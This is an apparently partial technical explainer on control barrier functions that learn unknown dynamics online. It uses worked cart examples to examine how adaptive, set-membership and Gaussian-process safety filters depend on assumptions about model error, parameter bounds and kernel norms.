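# Control barrier functions that learn unknown dynamics online: what their safety guarantees assume

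## How a control barrier function works, and what a wrong model does to it

Control engineers use a control barrier function to keep a machine, such as a car, drone or robot arm, out of dangerous states. The function turns a requirement about the whole future (the car never leaves the road) into a test on the command the controller is about to send. Engineers usually put the test in a small program between the controller and the motors. The program lets through commands that pass and replaces any command that fails with the nearest one that passes.

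The test needs a model of how the machine moves, and every such model is somewhat wrong. Researchers have therefore built control barrier functions that learn the missing part of the model from measurements while the machine runs, and have proved that many of them keep the machine safe. Each proof assumes something about the missing part, so its guarantee holds only when that assumption is true.

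In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving system never leaves a given set. Researchers who verify computer-controlled systems arrived at much the same conditions in the 2000s. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the modern form, with cars in mind, which checks such conditions inside an optimizer in real time.

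### States, commands and the safe set

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment. For the model car that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, drive around a simulated race track, the list has five entries: two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate. The command u is what the controller can choose, here a forward acceleration and an angular acceleration. The dynamics are the rule that links the two:

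dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The term f(x) gives the motion of the state when the command is zero, and g(x) gives the direction and strength with which the command acts. Both can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the command enters only as a multiplier of g(x). Because of this restriction, the safety test takes little computation.

The designer then chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the states that count as safe, which form the safe set, and negative elsewhere. The safe set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves, and papers in this field call a system safe when this condition holds.

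The function h often has to be stricter than a plain description of what the machine may do, such as "inside the track boundaries". A car can be inside the boundaries but heading for the wall too fast to stop. For this reason, the safe set that Wang and colleagues compute for their car shrinks away from the track edge as the speed rises. Finding a good h is usually harder than using one, and no general recipe exists. Everything below assumes a suitable h is given.

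### The barrier condition

As the state moves, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where ∇h is the gradient, the list of slopes of h in each direction. The barrier condition puts a floor under that rate:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α a positive number that the designer picks.

A function h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, at least one available command meets the condition. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h on the right-hand side, with value zero at zero. The plain multiple αh is a common choice, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) makes it too.)

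We can show in two ways that this keeps h from going below zero. The quicker way is to consider only the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. There the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition, so h cannot be falling when it would have to fall for the system to leave the set.

The other argument also gives a number. Multiply h by e^(αt) and take the derivative: the result is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So e^(αt)h never decreases, and therefore

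h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts positive, it can shrink toward zero but never reaches it. With α = 1 and h starting at 0.2, h is still at least about 0.07 after one second and about 0.01 after three.

Earlier versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. This is also safe, but stricter than necessary. If h is the distance to a wall, a car 50 metres away could never move to 49 metres. The term −αh lets the machine approach the edge, quickly when it is far away and more slowly as it gets close. With a large α, the machine brakes late and hard.

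The theorem assumes that the gradient of h does not vanish at the edge of the safe set. It also assumes that neither the dynamics nor the controller has jumps, so that the equation of motion has exactly one solution.

### The safety filter

A safety filter applies the condition to a controller that somebody designed for another purpose. That controller proposes a command u_nom. The filter then solves a small optimization problem:

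choose the u that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

The filter does this at every control step. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which an ordinary processor can solve in real time. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the solution when the command has no limits. The filter computes how much slack u_nom leaves in the condition. If the slack is zero or positive, u_nom passes through unchanged. If it is negative, the filter adds the smallest correction that brings the slack to zero, in the direction that raises h fastest.

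Real commands have limits, so the problem may have no solution. A car at full speed ten metres from a wall has no braking command strong enough to pass the filter's test. A filter is feasible at a state if at least one available command passes its test there. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how safety conditions and actuator limits conflict in this way. When no command passes, the programmer decides what the code does instead. In the drone simulations in *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026), the code falls back on the unfiltered command, which removes the protection just when the drone needs it.

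Sometimes a command directly affects only a higher derivative of h. For example, when h depends on position, a motor's force changes the speed, which then changes the position. In such cases, the designer applies the test to a combination of h and its rates of change, and that combination, like h, must be positive when the machine starts.

### A cart that must not pass position 1

The smallest example with all the parts in it is a cart on a straight track. Its state is one number, the position x. It must not pass position 1, so h = 1 − x. The motor sets a speed u, and something else, perhaps a slope or a draught, adds an extra speed d:

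dx/dt = u + d

As the cart advances, h falls at the same speed, so dh/dt = −(u + d). With α = 1 the barrier condition becomes −(u + d) ≥ −(1 − x), which rearranges to

u ≤ (1 − x) − d.

Suppose first that d is 0 and the filter's model also sets it to 0. At x = 0.8, the filter allows speeds up to 0.2, so it leaves a proposed speed of 0.1 unchanged and reduces a proposed speed of 2 to 0.2. If the controller always proposes at least the allowed speed, the cart follows x(t) = 1 − 0.2e^(−t). It is at about 0.93 after one second and 0.99 after three, and it never reaches 1.

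Now let the true d be 0.3 while the model still has 0. The filter goes on allowing u = 1 − x, so the cart really moves at dx/dt = 1.3 − x. From x = 0.8 this gives

x(t) = 1.3 − 0.5e^(−t).

The cart crosses the line when 0.5e^(−t) = 0.3, which is after ln(5/3), or about 0.5 seconds. It then keeps moving slowly and settles at 1.3. Every command along the way passes the test, but the test uses the wrong value of d.

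Once the cart passes the line, h is negative and the barrier condition requires h to rise, so the filter commands the cart to move backward. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because the same condition drives a system back if noise or modelling errors push it out of the safe set. That works after a brief disturbance, but a constant error stops the return at the point where it balances the filter's command. The cart therefore stops at 1.3, where the backward command of 0.3 exactly cancels d.

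In general the cart settles at 1 + d/α. Raising α from 1 to 10 would cut the overshoot to 0.03, but it would also raise the speed allowed at x = 0.8 from 0.2 to 2, so the cart would need a stronger motor and a faster control loop to stop in time.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) prove the general version of this result in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. Under a bounded disturbance, a suitably designed controller keeps the system in a somewhat larger set, whose edge lies at h = −(a term that grows with the disturbance)/α. The controller's design matters because some systems can go much further past the limit than the cart does. Their example is dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the limit at x = 2. The command u = 0 is safe there if there is no disturbance. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command, a state that starts at x = 2 grows without bound. With the command u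 = −x² instead, the same disturbance can push the state no further than 2.25.

The same thing happens on hardware. AL-Sunni and colleagues flew a small quadrotor past an obstacle while a fan blew it toward the obstacle. The filter used a fixed model that left out the wind, and the quadrotor crossed h = 0 in six of eight flights. In a separate test, the quadrotor was supposed to hover beside the obstacle in the same kind of wind, but it crashed after about eight seconds.

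The cart is a simple case because its true dynamics differ from the model only by a single added speed. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the general case, in which the true dh/dt equals the modelled one plus an error with two parts, one that depends on the state alone and one that multiplies the command. A drone with an unknown payload has the second kind of error, because the same thrust now produces less acceleration. The error in the filter's prediction then grows as the filter corrects harder.

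### The margin and its price

The remedy is to tighten the test. Let the filter use an estimate d̂ of the unknown part and subtract a margin m on top:

u ≤ (1 − x) − d̂ − m

The real cart then meets the true barrier condition whenever d ≤ d̂ + m. If the filter has no information and uses d̂ = 0, a margin of 0.3 is enough for a true d of 0.3, and any smaller margin is not. A cart that pushes to the limit comes to rest at 1 + d − d̂ − m:

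| Estimate d̂ | Margin m | True d | Cart settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The fourth row shows that if d really is 0, the margin needlessly keeps the cart out of the last 0.3 of its track. At x = 0.8, the filter even makes the cart back away from the line at speed 0.1, although it was in no danger of crossing. If its job were to fetch something at 0.9, the cart could not do it.

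Guarding against disturbances can degrade performance much more than that. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) simulate a system with two state variables in which a disturbance that swings between −3 and 3 repeatedly drives the state out of the safe set. Adding a term of size 1 to the command does not prevent this. A term of size 10 does, but by their formula it also moves the undisturbed resting point from 1 to 11. AL-Sunni and colleagues tried a filter with fixed worst-case bounds on wind and drag in their simulated obstacle course. The vehicle never hit anything, but it also failed to reach the goal from any of 26 starting points, because it climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and did not return.

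Part of this conservatism is avoidable. The margin has to be large only where h is near zero, so Alan and colleagues let it shrink with distance from the edge. If the cart's margin is 0.3e^(−5h), it is still 0.3 at the line, which is enough for d = 0.3, but with d = 0 the cart now gets to about 0.855 before it stops.

The larger saving comes from knowing d better, as the last two rows of the table show. If measurements put d at 0.25 with an error of at most 0.05, a margin of 0.05 suffices, and the cart stops somewhere between 0.9 and 1.0. This is the reason for learning while the machine runs. However, the cart is now guaranteed to stay safe only if the error bound is correct. If d is actually 0.6, a filter with d̂ = 0.25 and m = 0.05 lets the cart settle at 1.3, just as the naive filter did.

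### Lipschitz constants, thresholds and regime changes

An error bound has to cover states that the machine has not visited yet, and measurements alone cannot provide that. Something must limit how different the next place can be from the last one. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's value can change per unit change in its input. In the notation of Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, a function F has Lipschitz constant L if

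‖F(x₂) − F(x₁)‖ ≤ L‖x₂ − x₁‖ for every pair of inputs.

Suppose the cart has measured d = 0.1 at position 0.5, and d has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. At position 0.9, which is 0.4 away, d can differ from 0.1 by at most 0.2, so a margin of 0.2 around the old measurement is enough. The margin is proportional to the assumed constant. If the constant is 2, d at position 0.9 can be anything from −0.7 to 0.9, and the necessary margin of 0.8 would stop the cart well short.

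Functions that jump have no Lipschitz constant. Two kinds of jump matter here, and the remedy for one makes the other worse.

A threshold is a jump in the dynamics between neighbouring states. For example, a car's tyres grip a dry road but lose their grip a metre later on a patch of ice. A regime change is a jump in the dynamics from one moment to the next, as when rain starts and the road the car is already on turns slippery.

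The cart's d can change with position or with time. Suppose the track is level up to position 0.9 and slopes beyond it, so that d goes from 0 to 0.3 there. With d = 0 in the model, a cart starting at 0.8 reaches the slope after 0.69 seconds and crosses the line 0.29 seconds later. The cart would move in exactly the same way if the whole track were level and somebody tipped it 0.69 seconds into the run, so we can't tell the two cases apart from measurements of that run alone.

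The difference appears on the next run. If the slope was always there, the old measurements are still correct (d is 0 below position 0.9 and 0.3 above it), and a filter that stores them by position can use them to predict d. If somebody tipped the track, the measurements from before then are now wrong at the positions where the cart took them. Averaging them with an equal number of new ones would give 0.15, half the true value, so the filter should discard them. But a filter that discards data by age will also lose its measurements of the ice patch, which the cart will cross again on the next lap.

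Authors do not always separate thresholds from regime changes. AL-Sunni and colleagues simulate a drone descending through horizontal bands of wind whose direction flips from each band to the next, and they treat each crossing as a regime change. The bands stay in place, so a drone that flew back up would meet the old wind at the old height. In the terms used here, they are thresholds. In an experiment from the same paper, a drone hovers with a mass swinging from a rope and the experimenters cut the rope, which is a clear regime change.

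Jumps also violate an assumption of the theorem's standard form, which requires the dynamics to be at least locally Lipschitz continuous. This means that around each state, some finite constant limits how fast the dynamics can change as the state changes. No such constant exists around a threshold where the dynamics jump.

### Three assumptions about the unknown part

Filters that learn d differ mainly in what their designers assume about it, and so in which past measurements still count.

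Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the unknown part of the dynamics consists of known functions multiplied by a few unknown constants, such as a mass. Because these constants are the same in every state, parameter estimation can use a measurement from one state to improve the model in the others.

Castañeda and colleagues assume a smooth function with no known formula, so a measurement mainly gives information about nearby states. They use a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns an estimate and an uncertainty at every input, to work out how far from the measured state that information is useful.

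AL-Sunni and colleagues assume that the dynamics will jump without warning, so only the last few measurements are relevant. Their filter uses those measurements to choose from a set of ready-made models.

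## The view that only a few constants are unknown: adaptive barrier functions

Engineers usually know the form of a machine's equations of motion before they know the numbers in them. At speed v, a car meets a resistance of roughly

f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

and one car differs from another only in the three coefficients. Taylor and Ames use this formula in their main example, a car on adaptive cruise control that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. If the formula is right, the filter has only three numbers to find. Measurements at a few low speeds then also fix the resistance at 35 m/s, even if the car has never driven that fast.

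Engineers can also get a conservative range for a physical constant, such as a mass, an inertia or a damping coefficient, from specifications, tests or physical limits, as Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*.

The methods need the constants to enter the dynamics as multipliers:

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

Here θ is the list of unknown constants and F(x) holds the known functions that multiply them. For the cart, F = 1 and θ = d. The equations for other machines need some rearranging to fit this form. A drone's acceleration depends on one over its mass, so Daş and colleagues estimate the error in 1/m instead of the error in m. Robot arms are harder to fit because the forces at their joints are linear in the unknown masses and inertias, but solving for the acceleration means dividing by the arm's inertia, which makes the equations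 nonlinear in those unknowns. *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems* (Mirtaba and Cohen, 2026) therefore works with the forces directly.

### An estimate that protects the barrier

Taylor and Ames run the barrier test with an estimate θ̂ in place of θ, and they change the estimate continuously. When h does not itself depend on θ, their update law is

dθ̂/dt = −γ ∇h(x)·F(x)

where the adaptation gain γ is a positive number that the designer picks. (With several constants, γ becomes a matrix, and its smallest eigenvalue takes the place of γ in the bound below.)

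For the cart, ∇h = −1 and F = 1, so the law reduces to dd̂/dt = γ. The estimate of d rises at a steady rate whatever d is. Unusually for a learning rule, the law does not use the cart's measured speed. Taylor and Ames designed it to make the unknown error cancel out of the safety proof, not to find d.

The proof follows the quantity

H = h − (d − d̂)²/(2γ),

which is the barrier minus a penalty for being wrong about d. The true rate of change of h is −(u + d), or −(u + d̂) − (d − d̂). As d̂ rises at rate γ, the penalty term contributes exactly +(d − d̂). The two unknown pieces cancel and leave

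dH/dt = −(u + d̂),

where everything on the right is known. If the filter allows only u ≤ −d̂, then H never falls. Since h is never smaller than H, the cart stays safe as long as H is not negative at the start.

This is where the initial estimate matters. H starts at zero or above only if h(0) is at least the squared initial error divided by 2γ. Nobody knows that error, so Taylor and Ames assume a bound c on it, and the designer must choose

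γ ≥ c²/(2h(0)).

Suppose the cart starts at 0.8 with d̂ = 0, and d can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. The gain γ must be at least 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. With that gain and the worst case d = 0.5, a cart that pushes as hard as the barrier condition allows moves at speed 0.5 − 0.625t. It advances 0.2 in the first 0.8 seconds, touches the line and turns back. Any smaller gain would let it cross. If the cart starts at 0.98 instead, the gain must be at least 6.25. Doubling the possible error quadruples the required gain.

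Mirtaba and Cohen explain that control engineers dislike large adaptation gains because they can excite motions that the model leaves out, amplify sensor noise, drive the motors to their limits and cause unstable oscillation. A designer could also satisfy the inequality by starting far from the edge of the safe set or with a good first guess of the constants, but often the designer can change only the gain.

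With d = 0.3 and the same gain of 0.625, the cart stays safe but is useless, because it turns back at about 0.87 and then retreats faster and faster as d̂ keeps rising long after it has passed 0.3. Taylor and Ames acknowledge that their notion of safety does not require the estimate to converge, or even to stay bounded. One version of their cruise controller keeps two estimates of the same three coefficients, one for the barrier test and one for holding the desired speed, because a single estimate may not be able to follow both update laws.

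### Why the first condition was conservative, and how a known range repaired it

The requirement u ≤ −d̂ is the old, overly strict condition dh/dt ≥ 0, computed with the estimate. Putting −αh back on the right-hand side relaxes the condition but breaks the proof. The proof would need −αH, and computing H requires knowing d. Since h is larger than H, using h makes the condition too loose. On the cart with α = 1, γ = 0.625 and d = 0.5, the relaxed filter lets the cart reach 1.03.

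A larger gain would keep this cart within its limit, but Taylor and Ames show that it does not help in general. Their counterexample is in effect the same cart with a limit on each side, so h = 1 − x². If the controller uses the relaxed permission, the position and the estimate settle into a cycle that takes the cart past its limits, whatever α and γ the designer chose.

Their practical fix was to replace h with a function that is constant beyond a chosen distance from the edge of the safe set, so that neither the filter nor the update law acts far from danger. In the cruise-control simulation, the filter started with resistance coefficients ten times too large. Overestimating resistance is dangerous because the filter then overestimates how much drag will slow the car. The car still kept a safe gap, whereas a non-adaptive controller with the same wrong coefficients did not.

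*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) shows that this fix is flawed because it can make the command chatter between two values. A steady drift carries the machine down to the distance where the flat part ends, and there the filter switches on a push. Once the estimate is larger than the true drift, the push carries the machine back into the flat part, where the filter switches off, and the cycle repeats. The underlying theorem does not allow a controller with such jumps.

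Lopez and colleagues assume that the constants lie in a known range, and write ϑ for the largest error the range permits. The rate of h computed with the estimate must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h − ϑ²/(2γ)).

The bracket contains only known numbers and is never larger than H, so H now meets an ordinary barrier condition. In effect, the filter brakes the cart for a line slightly short of the real one, and the gap allows for error in the estimate while it adapts. For the cart, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 gives ϑ = 1, so a gain of 10 leaves a gap of 0.05, and doubling the gain halves the gap.

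The machine may now approach the edge and the command no longer chatters, but the filter can still be very conservative. On the cart, if the designer caps d̂ at 0.5, the top of its range, it climbs to that value and stays there. With d = 0.3, the cart then settles at 0.75, whereas a worst-case margin of 0.5 with no adaptation would have let it settle at 0.8. The cart is an extreme case because ∇h·F always has the same sign, so the estimate can only rise. But Lopez and colleagues found something similar when they simulated an aircraft pitching up into a half loop. Without further data, their new condition was about as conservative as the flattened barrier. To be less conservative, the filter has to use measurements to narrow the range.

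### Set-membership estimation, and what happens when a constant changes

Set-membership estimation keeps every value of θ that is consistent with all the measurements so far. If a measurement of the rate of change can be off by at most e, it allows only the values for which

|dx/dt − f(x) − F(x)θ − g(x)u| ≤ e.

The filter intersects this set with the one it already had. *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) describes the technique as a common tool of adaptive model predictive control, which plans commands over a short horizon. Classical adaptive control keeps a single estimate without estimating how wrong it might be.

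The set can only shrink, and Lopez and colleagues prove that their filter stays safe as it shrinks. In the half-loop simulation, the aircraft had a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second and two unknown aerodynamic constants. The data cut the range of one constant by 63.0% and the other by 90.5%, and the aircraft then reached 97.9% of its pitch-rate limit.

In the cart example, d is again known at first only to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and readings of d are off by at most 0.05. A reading of 0.30 means that d is between 0.25 and 0.35, so the filter discards all other values. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the filter guards against the largest value in the remaining interval, and we ignore the small gap that depends on the gain. The cart then settles at 1 + d minus that largest value. The last two rows of the table show two different ways to continue from the second row.

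| True d | Reading | Values the reading allows | Values kept | Cart settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | none yet | any | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.95 |
| moves to 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.33 to 0.35 | 1.03 |
| moves to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 | none | no valid test |

One reading gives the cart 0.15 more track. But if d then moves to 0.38, the interval after the next reading excludes the true value, and the calculation doesn't flag an error. The interval is also five times narrower, so the estimate looks more certain than before, and the filter lets the cart cross the line. The error can persist because any reading between 0.28 and 0.40 still overlaps the interval. Only a reading above 0.40, which is more than 0.02 too high, would expose the change.

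The move to 0.60 is larger but easier to notice. No value fits both readings, so the set is empty and some assumption must be false. Either d may have changed, or a reading may have been off by more than 0.05, and the empty set doesn't show which. The filter can't restart from its original range either, because 0.60 lies outside that too. The proof by Lopez and colleagues assumes that the true constant is in every new set, so it doesn't cover the case where the set is empty.

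A larger error bound helps with small changes. With a bound of 0.15, the two readings of 0.30 and 0.38 leave a range of 0.23 to 0.45, which still contains 0.38. But the larger bound also makes the cart settle at 0.85 instead of 0.95 before the change. Lopez and colleagues describe the bound as a tuning parameter that sets how conservative the method is.

If d drifts slowly and its rate of change has a known bound, the filter can widen the old interval before each intersection. For example, if d changes by at most 0.02 per second and the second reading comes four seconds after the first, the old interval widens by 0.08 on each side, to between 0.17 and 0.43. Intersecting it with the new reading leaves 0.33 to 0.43, which again contains the true value. This method assumes a bound on how fast d changes instead of assuming that d is constant, and a sudden jump violates either assumption.

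Using data to shrink the range therefore improves performance by giving up tolerance to jumps in d. The cart that kept the full range of −0.5 to 0.5 would have settled at 0.88 when d moved to 0.38, and at exactly 1 if d had moved to 0.5. It tolerates any jump inside that range because its filter does not assume that d stays constant. AL-Sunni and colleagues have tested an adaptive filter in winds that reverse, where this tolerance matters most.

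### What later work relaxes

The methods so far assume that the unknown constants appear only in the part of the dynamics that does not involve the command. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) also allows unknown constants in the effect of the command, such as a drone's unknown payload. The worst case then depends on the command the filter is still choosing. The paper uses linear programming duality to turn the worst-case condition into constraints that an ordinary quadratic program can handle, and set-membership estimation to shrink the range of possible constants online.

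Several papers go after the large gain. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (2022) adjusts the gain while the machine runs, which lets the designer build the filter as though the current estimate were true. Mirtaba and Cohen keep the large gain but move it away from the motors. Their high-order tuner has two estimates. The first, ν, follows the old update law with whatever gain the starting condition demands. The second follows the first through a low-pass filter, which smooths out fast changes, and only this smoothed estimate enters the barrier test:

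dθ̂/dt = βγ(ν − θ̂)

In one simulation, the unknown constants were both 10, the initial guesses were 0, and the starting condition required a gain of at least 228. The simulation used a gain of 250 with β = 0.05, so the smoothed estimate followed ν with an effective gain of only 12.5. Both the filter with the high-order tuner and the one by Lopez and colleagues kept the position within its limits, but the high-order tuner gave smoother commands and needed less control effort.

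The smoothed estimate lags, so an extra margin has to cover the lag. On the cart that margin is 2/β, so β = 4 requires a margin of 0.5, as large as the worst possible d. The penalty was milder in their simulation because the unknown constants affect the h used there less strongly. Their filter still needs a known bound on the error in ν.

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, changes the update law itself. The new law adds a term for prediction error, the difference between the measured rate of change and the rate the current estimate predicts, so the estimate is at last drawn toward the true value. The old barrier term remains, but Kamaldar divides it by h(1 + h), which speeds up adaptation near the edge. At h = 0.02 this term is about 12 times as strong as at h = 0.2. (A further term helps steer the machine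 to its target.)

With a weight of 100 on the prediction error and no steering term, the cart with d = 0.3 settles at about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the capped estimate above. In Kamaldar's own cruise-control simulation, the car came within 0.17 m of its distance limit, whereas with a worst-case filter it came no closer than 2.81 m. In a second simulation, a robot rounding an obstacle in an unknown drift reached its target in 7.42 seconds instead of 8.40.

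Kamaldar's theorem requires no minimum gain. It holds from any state strictly inside the safe set, provided the constants lie within a known bound, so it can be applied again after the constants jump if the new values are within the same bound. But the effective gain still becomes large, because dividing by h makes the adaptation speed grow without limit as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. A computer that updates the estimate at fixed intervals cannot reproduce this. The proof also puts no limits on the command, although the simulations do.

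Daş and colleagues address the case where commands are limited. They require a simple, cautious backup controller that the designer has already shown to be safe for every value in the known range. At each step, their filter uses the current estimates to predict where the backup controller would take the machine. It then permits only commands that leave the backup controller able to keep the machine safe, with a margin for prediction errors.

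The margin depends on a Lipschitz constant and can grow exponentially with the length of the prediction. If the constant is 2, an error of 0.1 in the predicted rate of change can become an error in the predicted state of 0.32 after one second and 2.7 after two. The margins are largest at the start, when the constants are least certain, and sometimes no command passes the safety check. The machine then switches to the backup controller, which is much better than using an unfiltered command.

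They simulated a quadrotor about 59% heavier than its model, with six unknown constants, near a wall. A backup filter that relied on the model intervened too late and let the quadrotor drop below its minimum height. The adaptive filter kept it safe. The error bound of their example estimator shrinks according to how much the measured signals have varied, and the formula assumes noise-free data. No step compares the bound with new readings, so if the constants changed, it would keep shrinking around the wrong value, without the warning that an empty set gives.

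Lopez and colleagues left outside disturbances to future work. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) includes bounded disturbances along with the unknown constants, and covers controllers that act in discrete time steps, as real ones do. The method still requires the machine to start inside a tightened version of the safe set.

Taylor and Ames, Lopez and colleagues, Kamaldar, Mirtaba and Cohen, and Daş and colleagues all draw their evidence from simulations in which they wrote both the machine's true dynamics and the list of functions in F(x). These simulations confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show how often a real machine satisfies those assumptions.

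### What the guarantees still need

The functions in F(x) have to be the right ones. Take again the track with a slope beyond position 0.9, where d goes from 0 to 0.3. A filter that treats d as one constant will have narrowed it to between −0.05 and 0.05 on the level part. The first reading on the slope empties the set, when the cart has only 0.1 of track left. If the designer had known where the slope began, F(x) could have been 0 before it and 1 after it, and the steepness would have been a true constant. (F would then have a jump, so the standard theorem would still not apply there.)

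The guarantee also depends on having a range that contains the true constants, or a correct bound on the initial error. The machine must be able to carry out the command the test requires. To stay behind the line when d = 0.5, the cart needs a motor that can drive it backward at 0.5.

The methods that learn from prediction errors need the state's rate of change as well as the state itself. Sensors often do not measure that rate, and computing it from noisy positions amplifies the noise. Lopez and colleagues suggest adding the resulting error to the bound e. They also note that the range need not shrink in real time, so the computer can wait for later samples and smooth the signal before using it.

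None of this guarantees that the estimates become accurate. The data must also vary enough to separate the constants from one another. The classical requirement, persistent excitation, is that the integral of F(x)ᵀF(x) over every time window of some fixed length stays above a fixed positive level in every direction. The cart meets this requirement because F = 1 and there is only one constant to find. A car holding a steady speed fails it because its data vary too little to separate its constants.

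Kamaldar's simulated car has true coefficients of 7, 6 and 5, which give a resistance of 2,127 newtons at 20 m/s. A constant resistance of 2,127 newtons would fit every measurement at that speed equally well. But when the car slows to 10 m/s, the true resistance is only 567 newtons, so the constant model would overestimate the deceleration of a 1,650 kg car by almost 1 m/s². The known range of the coefficients prevents this error here because it rules out a constant term that large.

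This is why Kamaldar, and Daş and colleagues, stress that their safety proofs do not need persistent excitation. The performance gains, however, depend on varied data. When Lopez and colleagues replaced the half loop with a gentler pitching motion, the range of the first constant shrank by 16.5% instead of 63.0%, because the motion carried too little information about it.

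## The view that the unknown part is a smooth function: Gaussian-process barrier functions

Some forces on a machine have no short formula. When a drone flies low, for example, the air it pushes down comes back off the ground and changes its lift by an amount that depends on height, tilt and speed together. A designer who can't list the functions in F(x) can still assume that the unknown part, d, is smooth, so that it has similar values in similar states.

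Gaussian process regression uses this assumption to estimate d at every state, along with a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows away from them, so the filter can add a large margin where it lacks data. An adaptive filter with the wrong functions in F(x) does not indicate where it lacks data, and will extrapolate a car's drag from 10 m/s to 35 m/s with a narrow range around a wrong value.

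Without a drag formula, data from 10 m/s hardly narrow down the drag at 35 m/s, so the car has to keep measuring as it speeds up.

### The estimate and its standard deviation

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how closely the values of d at two states should agree. The usual choice is the squared exponential, also called the RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

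Here s is the typical size of d, and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which d changes noticeably. Designers choose both or fit them to early data. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) fits them to ten initial measurements.

Suppose the machine has taken N readings, which form the list y, and each has noise with standard deviation σₙ. The matrix K holds the kernel values between every pair of measured states. The vector k(x) holds those between a new state x and each measured state. The estimate (the posterior mean) and its variance (the posterior variance) are

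μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x)

The first formula is a weighted sum of the readings. The second takes s², the variance before any data, and subtracts the amount by which the measurements reduce it.

For the cart, take s = 0.5, ℓ = 0.2 and σₙ = 0.1, and suppose that it has a single reading, d = 0.3 at position 0.5:

| Position | Estimate μ | Standard deviation σ |
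|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

At 0.9, two length scales from the reading, the mean and standard deviation are close to their starting values of 0 and 0.5. A second reading at 0.6 would cut the standard deviation at 0.7 from 0.40 to 0.21.

The variance σ² depends only on where the cart has measured, not on the readings y. This becomes a serious weakness if the dynamics change.

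### The kernel norm

The standard deviation alone guarantees nothing, because the true d could match every reading and still vary wildly between them. The proofs rule this out by assuming a limit on d's kernel norm, a number that measures how large and how irregular a function is relative to the chosen kernel.

The definition starts from functions that are weighted sums of copies of the kernel, each centred at a different state. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, describe the unknown part this way:

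d(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + …

The squared norm adds up the products of the weights, each multiplied by the kernel value between the two centres:

‖d‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With the cart's kernel, a single bump of height 0.3 has norm 0.3/s = 0.6. If the norm of d is at most B, then |d(x)| is at most B·s, so B = 1 keeps the cart's d between −0.5 and 0.5.

Steep changes raise the norm much more, since they need large weights of opposite sign close together. If d climbs from 0 to 0.3 over a distance D, its norm is at least 0.3/(s√(1 − ρ²)), with ρ = exp(−D²/(2ℓ²)). This lower bound is 1.3 for a climb over 0.1 of track, 12 over 0.01 and 120 over 0.001. A function with a jump has no finite norm, so the track whose slope begins abruptly at position 0.9 violates the assumption whatever bound the designer picks.

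The proof needs a single bound on the unknown function's norm, fixed in advance, and it is far from clear that a designer can know it. Capone and colleagues note that the squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This property does not supply such a bound, because closer approximations to a steep function can have ever larger norms.

### How many standard deviations are enough

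Given a norm bound, there is a multiplier β for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

at every state and after every new reading. The number δ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. How useful the guarantee is depends almost entirely on β, and the published formulas for it differ enormously.

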